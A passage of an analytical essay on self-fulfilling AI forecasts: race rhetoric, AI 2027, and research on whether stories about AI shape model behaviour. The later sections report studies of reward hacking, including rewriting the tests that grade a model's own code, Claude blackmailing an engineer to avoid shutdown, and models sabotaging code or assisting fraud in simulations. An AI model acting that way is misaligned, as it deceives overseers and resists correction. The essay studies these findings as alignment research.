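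Suppose the chance of a serious AI accident in the next ten years is *R*(*f*) = 0.4 − 0.5*f*, where *f* is the announced forecast of that chance. The chance falls as the forecast rises because people who expect an accident do more to prevent one. The numbers here and in the later example of five developers are invented.

| Announced chance of an accident | Chance after people react |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
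| 10% | 35% |
| 20% | 30% |
| 26.7% | 26.7% |
| 40% | 20% |
| 80% | 0% |

Suppose the chance of an accident is 40 per cent when nobody expects one. If a forecaster publishes that figure, people take precautions and the chance drops to 20 per cent, so she seems to have exaggerated by a factor of two. If she then announces 20 per cent, people relax and the chance rises to 30 per cent. Only a forecast of about 27 per cent would match the chance that results from publishing it.

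The second row illustrates the critic's complaint about reassurance. If a forecaster announces a 10 per cent chance, the actual chance is 35 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if he had announced 40. The last row shows why a forecaster might want to exaggerate, since announcing 80 per cent eliminates the danger. But the formula holds only while people believe the forecaster.

Decisions often change abruptly, which breaks the condition in the proof. Suppose a government will pay for a safety programme only if the forecast chance of an accident is at least 30 per cent, and that the actual chance is 10 per cent with the programme and 40 per cent without it. No published forecast can then be right, because any forecast below 30 per cent leaves the programme unfunded and the chance at 40 per cent, while any forecast of 30 per cent or more gets it funded and lowers the chance to 10 per cent. Jordan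 (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that in his model of an economy, an accurate public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

Even when an accurate forecast exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would have to know how people will react, including how far they will believe the forecast. Nobody knows this about AI. What happens in one decade also couldn't show whether the chance of an accident had been 20 or 40 per cent. The model is still useful for asking whether announcing an outcome makes it more or less likely.

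### Five developers

In the accident example, announcing the outcome made it less likely. Suppose instead that five companies are developing powerful AI, and each will slow down only if it expects at least three of the others to. A forecaster they all trust announces which companies will slow down.

| Companies forecast to slow down | Companies that then do |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 |
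| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 |

If the forecaster names three companies, each of them expects only two others to slow down, so it carries on. The two she did not name expect three others to slow down, so they do. Only the forecasts "none will" and "all will" come true, and either one would be accurate for the same companies with the same technology and fears. Whichever of these two she announced, she would seem to be an excellent judge of the industry, just as whoever started the rumour about Merton's bank would have seemed to be a good judge of the bank.

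The good outcome is still possible if one company races regardless of what it hears, because the other four would still have three partners each, but it isn't possible if two companies do. In this model, a company that slows down alone doesn't persuade any others to follow, and it takes three such companies to bring in the rest.

Palacio-Vera's model has two kinds of people, "trackers" and "hermits". Trackers, like the five companies, cooperate if they expect others to, and they produce self-fulfilling forecasts, as in bank runs. Hermits do the opposite of what they expect most others to do. They cooperate when the common good is in danger and stop when enough others are looking after it, so forecasts about them tend to defeat themselves. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect a traffic jam are hermits in this sense.

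An AI company that hears its rivals are about to slow down may feel safe enough to join them, or it may see a chance to pull ahead. In the second case, a forecast that everyone will hold back is self-defeating. Some companies may race regardless of what anyone else does, and no forecast would affect them. Optimism about cooperation is therefore self-fulfilling only if enough of the companies would prefer to slow down together.

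*Price as Focal Point* (2026), a study of betting markets on elections and other events, concludes that a forecast is most likely to fulfil itself when it doesn't compete with a dominant signal such as polls or expert consensus. The head of an AI company hears from many forecasters and can also watch what her rivals release, so a single essay will seldom determine what she expects.

### Two kinds of pessimism

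The five developers illustrate why Häggström thinks pessimism about collective restraint is much more likely to fulfil itself than pessimism about solving alignment. He also considered what pessimists should say in public. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the dangers of advanced AI, said in 2022 that he thought humanity had very little chance of surviving it. Häggström at first thought Yudkowsky should have shown more humility, since many safety researchers admired him and might lose heart. He changed his mind in 2023, when Chris Olah of Anthropic published a chart of how difficult alignment might be, with labels from "trivial" through the steam engine and the Apollo programme to "impossible". Nobody knows where the problem falls on this scale. If an expert thinks it is near the hard end but hides his opinion, a developer may release a system that seemed safe in the laboratory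 but isn't.

This is convincing, though beliefs about alignment may affect effort more than Häggström allows. Garriga-Alonso left the field because he thought the problem was nearly solved, and others might leave because they think it is hopeless. People have most reason to work on a problem when they think it is serious but still open. Häggström also mentions that pessimism about alignment can help by giving people a stronger reason to pursue collective restraint.

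### Aschenbrenner's forecast of a race

Häggström applied his distinction to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published the long essay *Situational Awareness* in 2024. Häggström admired its account of the leading companies but thought its policy advice "super dangerous", because he found Aschenbrenner too optimistic about alignment and too pessimistic about whether China would ever hold back.

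In the chapter *The free world must prevail*, Aschenbrenner says he expects superintelligence to give whoever has it an overwhelming military advantage, perhaps enough to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. He thinks a lead of a few months might be decisive. An international treaty on safety "seems fanciful" to him, because each side would be tempted to break it and would fear that the other was about to. He concludes that the United States should protect its laboratories from spies, build up a lead, and use that lead to make other countries accept safety rules, as it did with nuclear weapons.

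He acknowledges that racing is dangerous, and says the risks are greatest in a close race, when both sides would abandon caution. A two-year lead would let the United States stop for six months at a critical point to check that its systems were safe, while a two-month lead would leave no time for that. His advice is reasonable if China is going to race whatever happens. In the terms of the five-developer example, he thinks neither country is a tracker, because the prize for breaking an agreement is too big, and if he is right about that, his pessimism is accurate.

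But if China's leaders would hold back under some conditions, acting on Aschenbrenner's advice could remove those conditions. A Chinese official who reads that America should seek the power to disarm its enemies has a strong reason to recommend a Chinese programme. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the Chinese government's intentions, and he expects it to take advanced AI seriously once it sees how fast the technology is improving. He doesn't consider whether American plans to win might have the same effect. In either case China would race after the United States began to, so a Chinese programme would not by itself show whether China was responding to the technology's progress or to American plans.

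### Has talk of a race produced one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could be harmful even if nobody was racing, because it could make cooperation harder and tempt developers to neglect safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) quotes him as calling the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. The article draws on a paper he co-wrote, so it presents his side of the dispute.

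According to Transformer, American fears of losing to China began in 2017, when China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. Companies soon used this fear to argue for the policies they wanted. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American research on facial recognition could let China get ahead. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen's firm told Californians that SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI cited China in support of every proposal in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, mentioning the country more than thirty times. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, said it was an open secret in Washington that people could get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it.

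China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as broadly capable as a person. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways of developing it. The government has not concentrated the country's computing power in one project, which a serious state attempt to build AGI would probably require. The heads of several Chinese companies say they want AGI, but they have much less money than their American competitors. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

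If this picture is right, the race was at least partly a fiction, and talking about it had not yet made it real. American politicians and executives had been talking about a race for almost nine years, and China's government still seemed more interested in using AI in factories and offices. This suggests that race rhetoric is less powerful than Ó hÉigeartaigh fears, or that it works slowly. A third possibility is that the rhetoric made China more eager to race but also led to American policy that made racing harder. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and a shortage of chips makes it sensible for China to concentrate on applications.

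There is some evidence that race rhetoric has harmed cooperation. In the summer of 2025, Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published a plan whose first sentence said that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant remarked that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. One remark can't show how much influence those people had lost, but it describes the mechanism that Häggström fears. However, Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence. A dialogue is a long way from a treaty, but it suggests that the rhetoric had not made cooperation impossible.

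### The dispute over AI 2027

The same charge became personal with AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over safety concerns, wrote it with Siskind and others. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival month by month. At a crucial point, an oversight committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending AI kills everyone, and in the other people settle the solar system.

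Saffron Huang, who studies the effects of AI on society at Anthropic, wrote on social media that aiming for accurate predictions of AI was "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". She thought the scenario in AI 2027 made a frightening future more likely by making it seem unavoidable and hiding the places where people could change it. AI 2027 had denied in a footnote that it was meant to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, and had expressed hope that what it described would not happen. Huang asked why, in that case, it had not drawn attention to what readers could do.

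Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a recorded conversation, includes her summary of Kokotajlo's reply. He did not want a self-fulfilling prophecy either, but he doubted that the scenario would influence companies and governments that much. His group would publish a positive vision and policy recommendations later, and these would make more sense to people who already understood where AI was heading by default. He also preferred a broad public discussion to quiet work by a few powerful people, because he thought there were "no adults in the room". Huang found this reasonable but thought that he underestimated his influence and should have waited until the recommendations were ready. (A separate complaint, that AI models will learn bad behaviour from reading the scenario, concerns training data.)

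Kokotajlo expects a warning to reduce the chance of what it describes, while Huang expects this one to increase it. Research on fear appeals supports her advice to offer recommendations more than her claim that the warning does harm. Warnings work better with a remedy, so publishing the recommendations with the scenario would probably have helped, but on average warnings work without one too. Huang's evidence that the scenario discouraged people was that a friend in AI safety had found it depressing.

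Her interviewer suggested, more hopefully, that an alarmed reader might write to Congress. They also discussed the claim that forecasts of an easy victory for Hillary Clinton in 2016 contributed to her defeat by persuading supporters that they didn't need to vote. The claim is hard to check because, as the interviewer said, nobody is likely to admit to staying home for that reason.

In May 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance, who said he had read the AI 2027 scenario, whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, and worried that China might carry on during an American pause and end up in control. Some critics took this as proof that AI 2027 had failed, since its most powerful reader had come away thinking about China. Defenders were pleased that Vance had not ruled out a pause.

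Both sides have a point, because AI 2027 makes two forecasts that probably have opposite effects. Its forecast that AI systems will escape control gives readers a reason to prevent that, while its forecast that America and China will race gives each country a reason to race. Vance's answer reflects both, although his party had worried about China for years and he might have said the same without reading the scenario. AI 2027 could have kept the first warning and weakened the second by showing in more detail how the two countries might check on each other. Huang complained that the scenario included very little coordination, even in the ending that goes well.

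### Predictions as commands

Véliz goes further than Huang and treats predictions by powerful people as attempts to exercise power. She discusses her book *Prophecy*, published in spring 2026, in the interview *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, 2026). She starts from the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a speech act, a sentence that does something instead of describing something. For example, a registrar marries two people by pronouncing them married. Véliz says that many predictions are commands disguised as descriptions, and that even "It will rain tomorrow" may mean "Take an umbrella".

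Predictions about people can also affect the outcome, Véliz argues, because people respond to them. A weather forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, but a student who hears that she will fail may do worse. When a financial agency says a country is in trouble, investors leave and the country ends up in trouble. The Maybe's *Beware the AI Prophets*, an October 2026 podcast, applies this to an executive who says AI will be doing your job next year. If enough employers believe him, they buy the product and reorganise their companies, and his prediction comes true. In her September 2026 essay, Véliz called uncritical belief in such predictions "obeying in advance".

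This describes sales forecasts well, but it fits warnings much less well, because someone who obeys a warning prevents what it predicts. If an executive says that AI may destroy humanity and governments respond by restricting his company, they have reacted to his forecast without making it come true. Véliz's answer is that he may be frightening people into giving him more power in return for a promise to control the AI he is making. Some executives may intend that, but listeners can take the same prediction as a command to stop them.

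Martin Cohen criticised the book in *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (The Philosopher, 2026). He disputed Véliz's claim that statements about the future can never be facts, and objected more strongly to her advice to live in the present and ignore the prophets. People who protect wildlife or try to stop a war have to think about possible futures and about power. In the interview, however, Véliz encouraged people to predict and prepare, and said she checks a weather app every day. Her advice to ask who gains from a prediction is sounder. Listeners can use the answer to judge how much weight to give the speaker's word, but a prediction may be true even if the speaker gains from it.

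### Does talk of extinction serve the industry?

Several critics make more specific versions of Véliz's charge that AI companies benefit when people talk about extinction. Disconnect's *Generative AI is a societal disaster* argues that the industry wanted a story of its own about AI's drawbacks, so Altman warned of a distant danger from superintelligence while presenting today's AI as nothing to worry about. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that treating superintelligence as humanity's destiny puts it above democratic government, the environment and corporate accountability. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* says that regulators are turning their attention to hypothetical systems while workers rely on outdated legal protection.

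Companies can profit from dramatic forecasts, because a product that might end the world also sounds like it could be worth trillions. Soon after Aschenbrenner published his essay, he started an investment fund that reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. He would profit if investors came to share his view of the future. But a person who believed his own forecast would make the same investments, so they don't show that he was insincere.

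The claim explains less well how companies respond when warnings lead to legislation. SB 1047 grew out of fears of catastrophe, and Andreessen's firm paid for a campaign against it. The industry's super PACs and Lehane's complaint about alarming talk are also evidence against the claim. If talk of extinction were mainly good for business, companies would have less reason to fight it. Many of the people giving warnings also have no company to promote. Yudkowsky doesn't run an AI business, and Kokotajlo gave up a job at one.

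The industry's interests are also divided, because vague alarm about a distant future costs a company nothing and may attract investors, while a specific demand for testing before release costs money. An executive can welcome vague alarm and oppose demands for testing, and Disconnect's criticism is strongest against those who do both. Noema's concern about distraction is mainly about the attention of officials, which Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did not measure. One of its examples is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covered discrimination and labour as well as frontier models. Trump revoked both sets of provisions when he revoked the order in January 2025, which suggests that a common opponent was a greater threat to them than either was to the other.

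*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text each from people who fear AI will cause human extinction, people who want to speed AI up, and scholars who study its present harms. It concludes that all three groups treat AI's course as fixed, which narrows the choices that governments consider. Three texts are a small sample, and two of them fit the conclusion poorly. By the paper's own account, the text on extinction calls for an international agreement to halt or strictly regulate AI, and the one on present harms says that communities can reshape or reject the technology. The third text, Andreessen's manifesto for speeding AI up, comes closest to saying that there is only one way to reach a good future.

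### How fear of AI helped to found OpenAI

The best documentary evidence that forecasts affected the course of AI comes from OpenAI's founding. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and several others announced OpenAI that December. The emails became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

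Yudkowsky is the most famous pessimist about AI, and DeepMind and OpenAI are among the companies he most wanted to stop. But in February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Altman said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

The email is better evidence than the remark, because Altman wrote it at the time and in private. But he was also trying to recruit Musk, who was already afraid of AI and distrusted Google, so the email shows which argument Altman expected to work on Musk and perhaps not what mattered most to Altman. He made the remark almost eight years later, while teasing a critic. Altman has also used fear of a rival to raise money. According to a New Yorker report recounted in Transformer, he told American intelligence officials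 in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official concluded it was a sales pitch.

Altman's word is not the only evidence for this pattern. Researchers who found OpenAI's progress alarming left to start Anthropic. Like OpenAI's founders, they feared what the existing leader would do with the technology and responded by starting a competitor. Someone who hears that AI will be enormously powerful and that nobody can prevent it may decide to build it himself, more responsibly than his rivals, rather than relax or give up. Critics of reassurance and critics of gloom usually overlook this effect.

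To call Altman's forecast self-fulfilling, we would have to know what would have happened without it, which is Biggs's test. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, so somebody would probably have built similar systems without OpenAI. If Google would have done so just as quickly, the forecast was correct but not self-fulfilling. But Aschenbrenner notes that Google had not yet concentrated its efforts when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and that it was competing seriously about eighteen months later. OpenAI probably made this competition start earlier, though nobody can say whether by months or years. Without OpenAI, the leading companies might also have employed fewer safety researchers, so it is uncertain whether OpenAI helped or harmed safety.

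People who say that the doomers brought about their own prophecy are usually confusing two forecasts. Altman predicted in his email that AI would arrive whatever anyone did, and he helped bring it about by acting on that belief. Yudkowsky's main prediction is that AI will kill everyone. The founding of OpenAI may have made that more likely by intensifying competition, but it has not fulfilled the prediction.

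### Trust and effort

Optimism tends to be self-fulfilling when the good outcome consists largely of people trusting one another, but it tends to make a good outcome less likely if getting there requires work that people do only because they are worried. A safe slowdown of AI would need both trust and worry, and a message that strengthens one can weaken the other.

The five developers are willing to slow down only because they think there is a danger. If someone convinces them that an accident is very unlikely, a company that would have slowed down with three others may now insist on all four, or see no reason to slow down at all. Reassurance about the technology therefore makes trust in rivals less useful. The combination that Häggström found in Aschenbrenner is so risky because it gives a company less reason to stop and less hope that others will stop with it. The opposite combination,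 alarm about the danger and confidence that rivals will cooperate, gives the five the best chance of slowing down together.

But that confidence has to be justified. If two of the five companies intend to race whatever happens, a forecast that all five will slow down can persuade the other three to slow down and fall behind, and they will not believe the next forecast. The same weakness appears in Palacio-Vera's model, where a forecast can make itself true among trackers only if they believe it. If inspectors could see inside all five companies, each company could check whether the others had slowed down, and belief in the forecast would matter less.

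## Stories about AI in the training data of AI models

Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has argued that stories about AI could come true even if no person believes them. He described this idea, called self-fulfilling misalignment, in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), an essay on his website that he linked to from LessWrong under the name TurnTrout.

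People write novels, film scripts, research papers and forum posts in which AI systems lie, seize power or refuse to be switched off. In pretraining, a model learns to predict this text along with everything else. Learning what machines usually do in such scenes helps it predict what happens after an engineer reaches for the off switch. The developer later tells the model that it is an AI assistant. If a user then gives it a task in which it is about to be shut down, the model may continue the scene as its training text did, even if it doesn't fear being switched off.

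The last step is the doubtful one, because post-training gives the model a second, very different picture of how an AI assistant behaves. Turner proposed experiments to find out which one affects its behavior more. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes him as saying the hypothesis is still "pretty hypothetical".

Models can work out a character from scattered descriptions. In a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours podcast, the researcher Owain Evans described a model trained on facts such as a person's favourite soup or composer. The training data would have passed even a thorough safety audit, but the facts fitted Adolf Hitler, and after training the model began to identify itself as him.

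### Documents about cheating

In early 2025, Anthropic had already reported an experiment on a milder kind of bad behaviour, reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure of success while defeating its purpose. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues used a language model to write two sets of documents about Claude. Claude constantly reward hacks in one set and never does in the other. The documents discussed reward hacking but contained no demonstrations of it that a model could copy.

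Hu and colleagues trained several models further on documents about either a cheating Claude or an honest one, then gave them tasks that tempted them to cheat, or "reward hack". In one task, the models had to write a glowing review of a phone, and hiding the phone's reported faults counted as cheating. In one of the most capable models, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent after training on the cheating documents and fell to 3.5 per cent after training on the honest ones. Another model showed no increase, and Hu and colleagues did not know why.

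The researchers then put one of the models through several realistic kinds of post-training. Every kind removed the most serious effect, attempts to rewrite the test that graded the model's own code, which had occurred in only 0.09 per cent of cases. Almost every kind removed the extra deception. A slight increase in reward hacking remained, though some of it may have been due to chance.

Another result suggests that post-training can hide a tendency without erasing it. Hu and colleagues took models whose post-training had made them seem uninterested in reward and trained them further in a setting that rewarded cheating. All of them cheated more, but those that had earlier been trained on text about Claude cheating reasoned their way into pursuing reward much more often.

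Hu and colleagues called this work preliminary. The documents about a cheating Claude came to 150 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), all on one subject and all naming the model. That is far more concentrated than text about AI on the internet.

### The reply from the AI 2027 team

Later in 2025, the AI Futures Project published *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* in response to the complaint that models would learn bad behaviour from its AI 2027 scenario.

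The group mainly argued that post-training matters more than pretraining. Claude mostly behaved like the helpful assistant Anthropic had trained it to be, and seemed to share the company's interest in animal welfare, which few internet writers and even fewer fictional robots have. When models misbehaved, for instance by flattering users, the cause was usually something that post-training had rewarded. The group expected post-training on hard problems to grow, and feared that it would teach models to treat every rule as an obstacle to success, which a model could learn without reading any stories about treacherous machines.

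The AI Futures Project thought Hu and colleagues had shown a real effect that would seldom matter, because it needed concentrated text and little later training. It added that one more scenario is a tiny fraction of the text that models are trained on. It also argued that developers can leave stories about bad AI out of the training data if they turn out to be harmful. And if those stories make models worse, it reasoned, stories about good AI should make them better, so developers could add some.

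The group also said that anyone who turns on a superintelligence hoping its pretraining text was cheerful enough has already failed. It compared this to riding in a car whose destination depends on everything people have ever written, and begging them not to mention Death Valley.

A commenter thought the reply was too dismissive. He suggested that a model falls back on characters from its pretraining data when a situation is unlike anything in post-training. Experiments in 2026 tested both views.

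### Training the same model on different stories

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch and varied the text about AI in the training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, which is far fewer than the leading commercial systems have. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a final stage called midtraining.

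Tice and colleagues trained one model on ordinary data. For another, they removed text about AI and about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Their filter caught 9.3 per cent of the web text. They trained the remaining two models on ordinary data plus invented documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. These documents described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model, and behaving well in the same situations for the other.

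Tice and colleagues tested the models on 4,174 questions that Claude wrote from AI safety texts, each with one acceptable and one misaligned answer. In one question, based on a passage in AI 2027, an AI designing its own successor can either follow its developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to itself. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. No documents covered the other 1,503, so these held-out questions test whether what the models learned carries over to new situations.

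| What the model read | Misaligned answers | Misaligned answers on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary data with AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary data plus documents about bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary data plus documents about good AI | 9% | 6% |

The good documents had by far the largest effect, and it spread to the held-out questions. The evidence that the bad documents did harm is much weaker, because they added only 6 points on the questions they covered and nothing on the held-out ones. Tice and colleagues could train only one model of each kind, so the 6-point gap might have been different in a second run.

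The fall from 45 to 31 per cent is also hard to interpret. The filter removed all kinds of writing about AI, including neutral and favourable writing, so the result doesn't show that stories about evil machines caused the higher score. A model that answered at random would give the misaligned answer half the time, so 45 per cent isn't a strong leaning towards bad behaviour. The ordinary model was also the most inclined to choose an answer because of its position in the list. Tice and colleagues put every question in both orders, which pushes the score of such a model towards 50 per cent, so part of the gap between the ordinary and filtered models may come from this preference for position.

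The timing of the bad documents mattered more than their number. When Tice and colleagues added them only in midtraining, using about a tenth as many, the model gave misaligned answers 67 per cent of the time. When the documents came in a short extra stage at the end of training, the rate was about 74 per cent, and 68 per cent on the held-out questions. These rates are well above chance, so bad text can make a small model answer badly if it comes late enough in training.

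### What post-training changed

Tice and colleagues then post-trained all the models the same way, first on about two million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The next table shows results on the questions that the documents covered, when the models received only instructions on how to answer.

| What the model read | Before post-training | After post-training |
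|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45% | 35% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 31% |
| Bad documents throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Bad documents in midtraining only | 67% | 45% |
| Bad documents at the very end | 74% | 46% |
| Good documents throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Good documents at the very end | 1% | 15% |

The differences shrank after post-training, but the models trained on text about good AI still scored much better than the others. Their scores did get slightly worse. Tice and colleagues think this was because the safety examples in post-training were mostly about refusing dangerous or abusive requests, whereas the questions were about deception and power.

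In the third row, a model whose training data included text about treacherous AI throughout surprisingly ended up better behaved than one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour represents it more distinctly, which gives post-training a clearer target to suppress. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *Alignment Pretraining* made a related argument against filtering, saying that a model trained without information about reward hacking will probably discover it eventually, and will then lack the context to recognise it as wrong and correct itself.

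This explanation is incomplete, because the same kind of documents did lasting harm when they came late in training. The model in the third row also began to improve early in midtraining, while it was still reading bad documents and before any post-training. Tice and colleagues couldn't explain this, and since there was only one model of each kind, it may be due to chance. The result counts against the view that more bad stories always produce a worse model, but it would be unwise to feed models stories about evil AI in the hope of improving them.

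One result weakly supports the mechanism Turner described. After post-training, adding the sentence "You are an AI assistant" raised the ordinary model's share of misaligned answers from 35 to 41 per cent, while the share for the filtered model, which was trained on little text about AI, stayed at 31 per cent. But the same sentence improved the answers of three models from other developers, so different post-training can apparently give the word "AI" better associations.

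All these figures come from tests in which a model chose between two written answers. A model could choose the acceptable answer and still behave badly in a long task where it uses real tools to pursue a goal. Tice and colleagues say their models were not capable enough to be tested on such tasks.

### Why Claude blackmailed engineers

Anthropic has run tests closer to that kind of task, on much larger models. In one simulation, a model acting on its own discovers that an engineer is about to shut it down, and it has a chance to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer up to 96 per cent of the time.

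Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tried to explain this in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such conduct or had failed to remove behaviour learned in pretraining. When they ran a reduced version of post-training on a smaller model, misconduct fell slightly and then levelled off, so post-training didn't seem to be teaching it. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, without the tools available in the simulation. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the model had treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and reverted to what it had learned in pretraining. In a similar test about sabotaging cancer research, the model misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

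Kutasov and colleagues had written only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction, but Anthropic was more definite in public. In a post on X, quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*, the company blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, and Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) brought the claim to a wider audience.

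Anthropic's evidence that the blackmail came from pretraining is stronger than its evidence that stories about evil AI caused it. Pretraining text also contains many cornered people who resort to blackmail, so a model could have learned the behaviour from thrillers and court reports. To find out, Anthropic would have to train a large model without stories about evil AI and test whether it still resorted to blackmail. The explanation is also convenient for Anthropic, because it blames novelists rather than the company's choices about training data and post-training.

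The evidence for the remedy is stronger. Kutasov and colleagues generated stories, none of them about blackmail, in which a fictional AI follows Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out the values the company wants it to have. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories clearly reduced misconduct in the simulations. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the version for general readers, reports that a larger set of stories and documents about the constitution cut blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Models that began with this advantage kept it through further training by reward.

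Kutasov and colleagues found a more efficient remedy than stories. They trained a model on three million tokens of conversations in which users asked for advice about ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave thoughtful answers, which nearly eliminated misconduct in the simulations. Training on examples in which the assistant declined to misbehave, in scenarios very like the tests, had reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. Adding the assistant's reasons to those examples brought it to 3 per cent.

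Anthropic says that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have never blackmailed anyone in this test. This is a narrow result, because a model can learn to pass a particular test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike its training. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits can't yet rule out Claude taking catastrophic action. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in other simulated tasks.

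### How the AI 2027 team's reply holds up

Post-training doesn't always matter more than pretraining. When post-training covers a situation, it can override what a model read earlier, as the conversations about dilemmas did, but the earlier text still affects how the model behaves in situations that post-training doesn't cover. The commenter made this point in 2025, and Anthropic later found the same thing in Claude 4, which the AI Futures Project had offered as an example of good behaviour.

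Pretraining-style text can also change what post-training achieves. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values they were supposed to have, then on examples of good conduct. Two models given the same examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on first. So it makes little sense to ask which stage matters more without saying what each contained.

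The group's prediction about reward-driven training is still unresolved. Tice and colleagues didn't use the long training on hard problems that leading companies now rely on, and Anthropic tested only a modest amount of training by reward, aimed at making models harmless. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how their test was scored, fit the group's account at least as well as Turner's, because they behaved more like a system trained to get high scores than like a film villain.

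The argument that one text is too small a share of the training data to matter still holds, at least for ordinary essays and stories. If a novel of 100,000 words is about 130,000 tokens, the bad documents that Tice and colleagues spread throughout training would fill more than 40,000 novels. They raised misaligned answers by 6 points, and the increase disappeared after post-training. The smaller amounts of text that had large effects were all added late in training, at a stage where the developer chooses what the model is trained on. The argument applies less to everything people have written on AI taken together, since the filter caught almost a tenth of the web text. Tice and colleagues leave open whether larger models would need proportionally more text or a fixed amount.

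The group was also right that developers can change the data, although adding text worked much better than removing it. A model needs examples of an AI doing the right thing in a difficult position, which filtering doesn't provide. Removing text would also leave a model knowing less about the dangers of AI, making it less useful to researchers who want help with safety work or officials who ask it for advice.

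### Stories written for models

Siskind's programme helped to pay for Aaron Silverbook's novels about well-behaved AI. Silverbook now has a team called Hyperstition, which supplied stories for some of the experiments by Tice and colleagues.

Tice and colleagues tried training models on 5,219 works of public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a loyal AI companion. They also tried 28,872 stories about a virtuous being identified only by a special symbol, hoping that a model told to act as that being would behave better than one told to act as an AI. Both sets did much worse than plain documents about how AI systems behave in high-stakes situations, though the plain documents had an advantage because they resembled the test questions much more closely. Tice and colleagues point out that most of a novel is plot and scenery,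 and that their small models may not have been able to apply a lesson from a novel to a question about deceiving developers.

Anthropic had more success with fiction. Its stories totaled only 14 million tokens, about as much text as a hundred novels, but Anthropic used larger models and had each story written to show an AI acting on the values in the constitution. A model may learn much more from a story about an AI that faces a hard choice and makes it well than from one with a benevolent robot in the background. Nobody has compared the two kinds of story on the same model, so this is only a guess.

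Tice and colleagues found that even their good documents didn't protect a model against a known problem in which training on one narrow kind of unsafe answer makes it misbehave in many other ways. The documents also lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. The field is young, and Shallow Review's *Hyperstition studies* estimates that between one and ten people work on it full time.

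### What this means for people who speak in public

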